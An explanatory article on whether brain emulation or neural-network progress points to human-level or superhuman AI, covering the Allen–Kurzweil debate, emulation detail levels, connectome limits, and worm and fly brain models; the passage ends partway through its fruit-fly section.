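# Brain emulation, artificial neural networks and the prospect of superhuman AI

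## What is the argument about?

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at a stated level of detail. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple numerical units joined by weights, whose values are set by training on data. Early designers took the idea from nerve cells, but today's networks are not copies of any brain. Both subjects come up in debates about whether machines will match or surpass human intelligence, and people often treat two separate arguments about them as one.

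The complexity argument is that the brain is too complex to simulate, so human-level AI is far off. The extrapolation argument is that neural networks are already superhuman at some tasks, so superhuman general intelligence will follow. These arguments rest on different premises, so a point against one is not a point for the other, though people tend to treat it that way.

The complexity argument starts from a claim about biology and assumes that nobody can build human-level AI without first reproducing the brain, or at least understanding it. The extrapolation argument starts from a claim about programs and assumes that skill at separate tasks is a stage on the way to ability across most tasks. Neither assumption implies or rules out the other, so a reader can accept both arguments and expect superhuman AI to arrive after a long wait for neuroscience. A reader who accepts only the complexity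 argument expects a long wait and doesn't see a chess program as evidence of anything broader, while one who accepts only the extrapolation argument expects engineers to succeed without reproducing or understanding the brain. Someone who rejects both needs other evidence to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The two conclusions conflict only if the extrapolation argument includes the claim that superhuman AI will arrive soon. Even then, refuting one argument doesn't establish the other, since an argument can fail while its conclusion is true.

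A stronger version of the complexity argument says that reproducing a brain is impossible, not just a long way off. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who works on brain-machine interfaces, holds that the brain "is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). To conclude from this that human-level AI is impossible, one must also assume, as before, that such AI requires reproducing a brain.

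### Neurons, artificial units and training

A neuron is a nerve cell. Signals arriving on its branches raise or lower the voltage across its membrane, and when the voltage passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down a long fibre to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron slightly more or slightly less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and activity can cause lasting changes in strength, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as the basis of learning.

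An artificial unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a constant b of zero has a total of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A common choice for f outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so this unit outputs 0.6. A positive weight acts roughly like a synapse that encourages firing, and a negative weight like one that discourages it. Unlike a neuron, though, a standard unit has no spikes or chemistry.

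Training is the procedure that sets the weights. Suppose the right answer for those inputs was 1. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight, here −0.8 for the first and −0.4 for the second. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.88 and −0.36, the output rises to 0.70 and the squared error falls to 0.09. Training a large network repeats this over enormous numbers of examples and weights. The programmers choose the layout of the units, the data and the training rule, but they do not write the weights, and often they cannot explain what a given weight does. This matters because much of the dispute below is about whether someone has to understand intelligence before building it.

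### The exchange of 2011

The complexity argument took its best-known form in a reply to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence and transform human life. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 with "The Singularity Isn't Near".

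Allen and Greaves started from the difference between hardware and software. Faster computers would only run today's programs faster, they argued, and a singularity would need much more capable programs. In the passages that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, they say that writing such programs requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, and that researchers are "just scraping the surface" of it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays the case out as a choice between three routes to human-level software:

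- a detailed scientific understanding of the brain
- a way to duplicate brains
- the creation of something equivalent to a brain from scratch

Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves's objection to the understanding route is the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation between neurons they find. Allen and Greaves added that discovery in neuroscience is irregular, which makes a smooth exponential curve a poor model of it. In a passage reproduced in the reading notes *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work with occasional flashes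 of insight, and new paradigms that force scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled.

Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain without knowing why its design works would not avoid the problem, because even a very good scan leaves out how the parts behave. They compared this to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the comparison at the time. They also judged that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was far from the goal and not improving exponentially, and that the complexity brake applied there too. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but expected it to take a very long time.

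Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine about a week later with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, which he had written partly to answer the objection that "the brain is too complicated". Allen and Greaves had also pointed out that Kurzweil's law was not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil defended it by comparing it with thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one particle in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. In the same way, he argued, the overall trend in technology is predictable even though individual projects are not. He said that when one technology reaches its limits, pressure builds to find another, as happened when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes.

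The comparison with a gas is weaker than it looks. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the random motion of its particles, and they can use the derivation to work out when that behaviour will hold. Nobody has a similar derivation for the price of computing. The trends that Kurzweil called predictable are also price-performance and capacity, whereas Allen and Greaves's main doubt was about software.

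Kurzweil argued that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain, and he denied that he had ever proposed to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding what its parts do. His plan was to learn how each type of neuron works, find out how the larger modules connect, and use the resulting methods to guide AI research. He largely agrees with Allen and Greaves about the value of understanding the brain, but disagrees with them about how soon that understanding will come. He also remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. This remark probably weakens the complexity argument more than the rest of his reply does, because it challenges the premise that AI has to wait for neuroscience.

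Others defended the duplication route directly. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that Allen's demand for understanding was misplaced because scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. A running copy of a brain does not need a theory of how billions of neuron and synapse responses add up to planning or speech, so Cannon can be right that this kind of understanding is unnecessary. But the copy does need rules for how each type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs, and a scan alone does not supply them.

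A commenter on the forum page *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a precondition for a singularity. This is a little unfair, since building from scratch was one of the three routes. Allen and Greaves are more vulnerable in their claim that the software has to come after the science of cognition. If training can produce a capable program whose workings nobody designed, building from scratch may not need that science, and the brain's complexity would then matter much less to that route.

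AI Impacts makes a different criticism, that Allen and Greaves described the pace of progress and the distance left only qualitatively. Progress may be slow and the distance long, but no one can conclude that the work will miss a particular year without some measure of both. AI Impacts also notes that people with at least as much expertise disagree with Allen and Greaves, and treats the matter as open. The criticism about measurement also applies to Kurzweil wherever he moves from measured trends in hardware to unmeasured trends in understanding.

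Duplicating a brain and building an AI from scratch call for different evidence. Judging the first route requires knowing how far a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses) predicts what a brain does, how well existing models of animal brains perform, and what it would take to scan and run a human one. Building from scratch depends on whether engineers need biology's methods, and on what trained networks can and cannot do. Understanding the brain would help with either route, but how much understanding each one needs is an open question.

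### Simulation and emulation

The word "simulate" in the complexity argument covers two things that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes, following a framework that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it need not reproduce what happens inside the system. An emulation matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps. The definition of emulation includes a chosen level of biophysical detail, because a modeller has to decide whether to represent, for example, whole neurons or the individual molecules within them. Nobody yet knows which level is enough for a brain. A model can also count as an emulation without being accurate, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured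 by comparing the model's predictions with a biological reference.

The argument's example is a language model, a neural network that generates text, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the diary's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the author's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages, and training on those pages cannot determine which one did.

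The complexity argument is strongest when "simulate" means "emulate", because the modeller then has to reproduce the intricate interior of the brain. It is weaker when applied to human-level AI, since a machine that could learn and do what people do would not have to be a particular person. The diary model's failure to be a particular person shows that matching outputs is a poor way to copy an individual, but it leaves open how much general ability a network could acquire from the writing of millions of people.

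### Narrow, general and superhuman ability

A narrow AI system performs one kind of task and cannot apply that skill to others. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and Watson, IBM's program for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as examples when explaining the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's distinction. The science writer Matt Ridley reported that Allen made a similar point about Watson in 2011, calling its knowledge brittle and domain-specific. As an example of what such programs lacked, Allen gave the inference that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance, which any adult can make without having studied tightrope walking.

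General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The last condition excludes a large bundle of narrow programs that covers many tasks but cannot handle a new one. Because "most" has no exact threshold, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is general.

"Superhuman" causes more confusion because people apply it both to a skill and to a mind. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, but superhuman intelligence means performance above the best people across most cognitive tasks. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of the singularity, set a higher standard in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he wrote of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard,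 a machine that outperformed everyone in all but one of those dimensions would not qualify.

The extrapolation argument therefore has to cover a gap in breadth, from one task to most tasks, and a gap in height, from ordinary human performance to better than the best. A system can close one gap without closing the other. A program that did most office work about as well as an average employee would be fairly general but not superhuman, while Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but could do nothing else. Another win at another board game would add to the evidence about height. Whether it would also be evidence about breadth depends on how the program won, especially whether any of what it learned carries over to a task it was not trained for.

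## Is a wiring diagram enough to predict what a brain does?

Turning a connectome, or wiring diagram, into a working model also requires a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and values for the quantities in that rule, such as the strength of each synapse. Neuroscientists disagree about how detailed the rule has to be and how many of the values they can work out without measuring them in a living animal. A model based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system correctly predicted what many cells respond to, but one based on the wiring of a millimetre-long worm did badly at predicting how signals spread from neuron to neuron.

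Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the problem in a general form. A system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next according to some function f of its inputs I and its current state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A model emulates the system if its state changes according to the same function, f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A connectome narrows down f by showing which neurons can directly influence which others through synapses, but it does not fully specify it. Exact prediction is too strict a test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two copies no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the random noise a brain already copes with.

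### Levels of detail

How much to include in x is a choice. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, in a scheme they adapted from John Fiala.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions with particular functions, and the links between them |
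| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
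| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes are, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the level above it. Modelling the brain near the bottom of the table takes huge amounts of data and computing power but little theory of the brain, because physicists understand basic mechanics well. Near the top, a modeller needs much less computing power but has to know what each part of the brain does, and Allen and Greaves thought that kind of understanding was a long way off.

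Whole-brain emulation is practical only if modelling the brain at some intermediate level of detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer can reproduce its bits without modelling the currents in its transistors, because the details of those currents don't affect the logic. But in a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, and nobody can predict the large-scale flow without modelling the small scale too. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like this. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances in a brain sometimes have large effects.

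An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture what ion channels and other molecular machinery add to the computation. The voters had no working emulation at any level to learn from, so the poll is evidence only of what informed people expected in 2007.

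Zanichelli and colleagues set out criteria for emulation in a table whose rows run from pure simulation upwards in realism. The last row, labelled "minimal brain emulation", has these entries:

- a complete and accurate connectome, with verified synaptic connections
- neurons from roughly the whole body
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells other than neurons
- full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections
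- neurons divided into compartments
- several interacting systems of neuromodulation, with feedback
- a time resolution of microseconds or faster

A connectome supplies the first entry and helps with the next two, but it gives little help with the others. The row above lists point neurons, simpler plasticity rules and a time resolution that matches the timing of spikes. These entries are a proposal about what might matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that only experiments and models together can settle which details are essential.

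### Point neurons and compartment models

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the standard example of a point neuron, and it belongs to level 4. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

V_rest is the voltage when there is no input, I(t) is the current arriving from the synapses at time t, and R is the electrical resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops to a reset value.

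If each incoming spike delivers its current instantly, the voltage jumps by a fixed amount and then decays in proportion to e^(−t/τ). *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) uses a version of this model in which τ is 20 milliseconds and an excitatory input adds 5 millivolts. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest and three excitatory spikes arrive 5 milliseconds apart. The first raises the voltage to 5.0 millivolts above rest. The voltage decays to 3.9 before the second spike raises it to 8.9, then decays to 6.9 before the third raises it to 11.9, which is past the threshold, so the neuron fires. If the same spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the peaks are only 5.0, 6.8 and 7.5 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire. More spikes at that pace would not make it fire either, because the peaks level off at about 7.9 millivolts.

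A modeller needs more than a list of connections, because the list doesn't include τ, the threshold or the size of the jump, and changing any of these can change whether the neuron in the example fires.

In a point neuron it makes no difference where on the cell an input arrives. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain, receives thousands of inputs spread over a tree of branches called dendrites, and inputs on the same branch can affect one another before anything reaches the cell body. A compartment model divides the tree into short pieces and gives each piece its own voltage:

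C dVⱼ/dt = Σₖ gⱼₖ(Vₖ − Vⱼ) + Iⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the voltage in piece j, C is its capacity to store charge, gⱼₖ is how easily current flows to it from a neighbouring piece k, and Iⱼ is the current through its own membrane and synapses. Most of the biology is in Iⱼ, which depends on ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. A detailed model of a single cortical neuron can involve thousands of such equations. Philip Shiu and colleagues avoided this in their model of the whole fly brain by using point neurons, which treat each cell as a single piece.

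### What a connectome leaves out

Nearly all existing synapse-level connectomes come from electron microscopy of dead tissue. The images show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little about which molecules are present. Modellers often assume that a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five, but the count is only a rough guide to strength, and it doesn't show whether the connection excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, point out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, such as starburst amacrine cells, which release both GABA and acetylcholine. It is also unclear from anatomy how long a spike takes to have an effect and how long the effect lasts.

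The map also omits ion channels, so it does not show whether two similar-looking neurons will fire alike. Neuromodulation can change which connections are effective, as it does in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements. One wiring diagram therefore contains several possible circuits, and the animal's chemical state helps determine which is active. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also affect neural activity, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers still poorly understand their functional importance.

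A connectome also leaves out plasticity, which changes the connections themselves. It shows one animal's synapses at one moment, and they would have kept changing if the animal had lived.

Better maps could fill some of these gaps. Expansion microscopy swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves labels attached to particular proteins. A map with those labels would show more about receptors and cell types, but researchers would still have to work out how a given set of proteins affects a cell's behaviour.

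### How complicated is one neuron?

Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) was enough to predict the neuron's spikes from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. By this measure, such a point neuron is about as complex as one artificial unit that receives a short history of input.

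They then tried a compartment model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The modelled cell received random input at synapses throughout its dendritic tree, and each network had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire. Ordinary fully connected networks failed. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every point in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. In the journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the requirement is five to eight layers.

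Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, synaptic proteins that pass more current when the local voltage is already raised. Because of them, neighbouring synapses that are active together can have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it just as well. Electron microscopy generally does not show which receptors a synapse has, so a standard connectome omits the feature that mattered most in this experiment.

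Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their seven-layer network is an upper bound on what it takes to model a cortical neuron, since a much smaller network might do the same job. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a unit with slowly decaying internal variables, loosely modelled on how charge and chemicals build up and drain away in a cell. It reached the same standard on the same data with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had needed around 10 million. A variant that first sums neighbouring inputs on each branch needed about 8,000, less than a thousandth as many as the original network, to model the same neuron.

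Even by the smaller figure, the cell is more complex than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions needed between 10 and 20 internal variables, whereas an integrate-and-fire neuron has only its voltage. Performance also dropped sharply when they simplified the way the unit combined its inputs. Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares representative human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, and the imitation of the human cell was less accurate at every network depth tested.

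 The same paper attributes the difference to the human cell's larger and more complex dendrites and to the steeper response of its NMDA receptors.

All of these cells were computer models receiving artificial input, so living neurons could be more complicated. The experiments also don't show whether a circuit makes use of what its neurons can do. Testing that would require replacing detailed neurons with simple ones inside a working circuit and seeing whether the circuit's behaviour changed. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the weights of a cell's input synapses, while the deeper layers of the equivalent network stay fixed. If so, and if cells of one type are alike enough, a modeller could fit the deeper layers once and reuse them for every cell of that type.

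### Signals and wiring in the worm

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the natural animal for testing how far wiring predicts activity, because it has only 302 neurons and its connectome is the most mature of any animal's. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, an earlier analysis of that connectome, argued that wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

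Randi and colleagues tested this directly in worms engineered so that their neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, while recording the others. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs, about 6% of those measured, showed a reliable response. These responses include both direct signals and signals that travelled through other neurons.

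The wiring had some predictive value, since directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons further apart in the network. But many directly connected pairs had no response, by a standard as strict as the one used to identify responses. For a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome and estimating their signs from gene expression. The simulation predicted response sizes so poorly that its R² score was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

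Wrong strengths and signs could have caused the failure, so Randi and colleagues adjusted them to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding connections that were not in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. They then studied 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for one kind of signalling outside synapses, in which a neuron releases molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid. The mutants' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better than those of normal worms, as one would expect if these signals contributed to the mismatch. For example, stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond, and those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way.

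These results may not generalise far. The worms were immobile during recording, and the engineered strain is much less active than normal worms even when free to move. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and other properties, and errors in those would make anatomy look less informative than it is. Randi and colleagues add that drifting molecules may be unusually effective in an animal this small, since a larger brain might limit their speed, strength and reach. However, the direct connections with no measured response and the responses to RID don't depend on the simulation, and they are enough to show that this worm's connectome is an incomplete map of how its neurons influence one another.

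### Working out the missing values

If the map lacks values that a model needs, a modeller can try to infer them from what the brain does. Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" describes a difficulty with this. Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody can write down the rules that govern their behaviour. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Trying every possible number at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years.

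Turing's remark is about an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, whereas neuroscientists can also look inside the brain. Turing was also free to pick a program whose replies had no obvious pattern. Neurons are easier to learn from in at least some cases. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network that predicted a modelled cell's responses to inputs that were not in its training data. These differences weaken the argument of some later writers, who have taken the remark as a reason to think that nobody could infer a detailed model of the brain in any reasonable time.

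Some ambiguity remains even after looking inside. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed this with a three-cell model of the pyloric network, a circuit in the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion that produces a steady rhythm. They simulated more than 20 million versions, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that widely different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. Many settings will therefore do for anyone who only wants to reproduce the rhythm, but the rhythm alone can't identify the settings of a particular animal. Two settings that produce matching rhythms under one set of conditions could also produce different rhythms under another.

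In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome helps to predict neural activity. They treated one artificial network as the brain and trained another to reproduce its activity. Both had the same connection weights, but the second network had to learn the properties of individual neurons. The weights alone often did not determine the activity well. Adding recordings from a small subset of neurons removed much of the ambiguity, and the trained network then also predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons. This suggests that researchers may not have to record every cell. However, the networks were idealised, and a real connectome gives synapse counts, which are only a proxy for weights.

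Knowing what a circuit is for can also narrow down the missing values. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the pathways that a fruit fly uses to detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that all neurons of a type share the same properties, and that the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, with a scale factor for each pair of connected types. These assumptions left 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million for a model without the connectome.

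Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 values by training the model to detect motion in video, without recordings of neural activity. They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cells respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion, which took neuroscientists a great deal of work to establish in living flies.

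Both the wiring and the task contributed to this success. When Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model with only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, it predicted neural activity poorly. When they kept the full connectome but gave the unknown properties random values, the model still predicted the cells' preference for light or dark well, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly. Some functions of a circuit seem to follow from its wiring almost regardless of these properties, while others depend on them. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar division within the wiring of a fly larva, where the number and weight of a neuron's connections govern its overall response, and the exact pattern of wiring governs where inputs go.

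The contrast with the worm is smaller than it seems. Randi and colleagues were concerned with the size of the response in every pair of neurons, whereas the fly model's best-known successes are in predicting which stimulus a cell prefers, and a model can get a preference right while getting sizes wrong. The early visual system also suits models with simple neurons. Many of its cells are small and do not fire spikes, so treating each as a single compartment is a reasonable approximation, and its layout repeats regularly across the eye. Perhaps most importantly, researchers knew what the circuit does and could write it down as a training task, which nobody can yet do for most of a human brain.

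Researchers can sometimes reason from wiring to function without a training task. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's connectome to predict that six cell types of unknown function respond to the orientation of nearby edges. Such predictions are useful even before anyone tests them, because experimenters can use them to choose which cells to record and what to show the fly. Predictions about cause and effect require stimulating neurons and measuring what follows, as Randi and colleagues did. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the connectome to guide such work. In its model of the fly brain, activity breaks down into small, largely independent groups of neurons. If real fly brains are organised the same way, experimenters could study one group at a time.

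### Learning over hours and days

All the experiments above concern what neurons do within seconds. A model that got this right might answer a question much as the original brain would have, but without the right rules for plasticity it would not form the same memory of the conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species include the full range of human learning, so a model with fixed synapses would not meet them, however well it matched the brain's moment-to-moment activity.

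The rules for slow changes are harder to obtain, partly because examples are scarce. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their imitation of the integrate-and-fire neuron on 5,000 seconds of simulated activity, which is less than an hour and a half but contains 5 million one-millisecond steps. An equally long recording of a living animal would contain no complete example of a change that takes a day. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large-scale recordings usually last minutes to hours, and that in every species the longest recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life.

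Neuroscientists do have some rules for faster changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Physiologists can test this by making two cells in a dish fire repeatedly in a chosen order and measuring the synapse before and after. A memory that lasts for weeks is harder to study because the change may depend on gene expression, new proteins, neuromodulators and sleep, all acting over the same period. If a synapse is stronger a day later, researchers still have to work out which of these caused the change.

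Where in the neuron these changes happen is also uncertain. Beniaguev and colleagues assume that learning changes only the input synapses of a cortical neuron, but Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that parts of the neuron other than synapses can change too. If the way a neuron's branches combine signals also changes, a modeller cannot fit it once and leave it fixed.

Small errors in a slow rule can also build up. Suppose a model strengthens a synapse by 0.1% too much every hour. The error would be hard to notice in an afternoon's recording, but after a year it would make the synapse about 6,000 times too strong unless something else in the model limited its growth. Real brains have processes that keep activity within bounds, and a modeller would have to get those right as well.

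Mapping a connectome destroys the brain, so researchers cannot compare the same synapse before and after learning. They can instead compare different animals. For *C. elegans*, they have about ten complete connectomes, covering both sexes and five stages of development, and the wiring is similar enough between worms to make comparison informative. These comparisons show how the wiring typically changes as worms grow, but to learn what a particular experience changed, researchers would need to separate its effects from ordinary differences between worms.

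## What have simulations of worm, fly, mouse and human brains achieved?

Researchers have simulated nervous systems ranging from a worm's 302 neurons to networks with as many neurons as the human brain. The largest simulations are not the most accurate. A very simple model of the fruit fly's brain got about 150 of 164 predictions right when tested against real flies. The human-scale models have mainly shown that a supercomputer can simulate that many neurons.

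All of these models combine measurements with assumptions, and modellers often estimate unknown values by fitting the model to known data. A close match to those data is weak evidence that the model is right, because the modellers chose the values to produce it. A correct prediction about an experiment not used in the fitting is much stronger evidence, especially if the experiment involves switching a neuron on or off.

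### The worm

Critics of brain emulation sometimes object that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no convincing digital worm, Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. Several groups have tried to build one. A 2005 project called Virtual C. elegans simulated the worm's motor control, but used machine learning to estimate the biophysical values that nobody had measured. Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, was meant to fill such gaps with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, but the methods for tracking and recording neurons in a moving worm were still too immature.

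OpenWorm, an open collaboration launched in 2011, took its wiring from the 1986 diagram, which biologists had assembled from several worms. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers estimated the others from related channels in other animals. The simulated neurons drive the muscles of a simulated body, making it crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back. A living worm steers by what it senses, and OpenWorm could not yet reproduce the way worms follow chemicals, seek out a preferred temperature or learn.

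BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in the surrounding fluid and zigzags towards it, as real worms do. The model includes 96 muscles, 14 types of ion channel and 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. The team checked five of the neuron models against recordings from real cells, and grouped the other neurons by function to set their values. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in recordings of living worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

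That figure measures how well the team fitted the model. The fitting procedure did not strictly require each synapse to match the neurotransmitter that the real neuron releases, so the model could produce the right overall pattern with the wrong mixture of excitation and inhibition. Removing the synapses from the model disrupted its activity and forward movement. This confirms that the model depends on its connections, but not that a real worm's connections play the same role. Schons calls the behaviour of both digital worms limited and often inaccurate.

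No worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, the signalling molecules that probably carry many of the signals Randi and colleagues found outside the wiring. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity, without modelling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for at most about 20 seconds. If more training data kept reducing the error along the same trend, extending the predictions from 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks received no information about what the worm was sensing or doing.

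As critics say, there is no convincing digital worm. Modellers had the worm's wiring but lacked data on how its neurons behave, and these data are still scarce. One large set of recordings covers about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm at fewer than two images a second.

### The fruit fly

Researchers modelling the fly brain once had to guess its wiring too. The 2019 paper *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes a network of 20,089 neurons, about 15% of the brain. Software predicted the connections from images of the cells. Because so much of the brain was missing, researchers could learn little from such models about what a particular neuron does.

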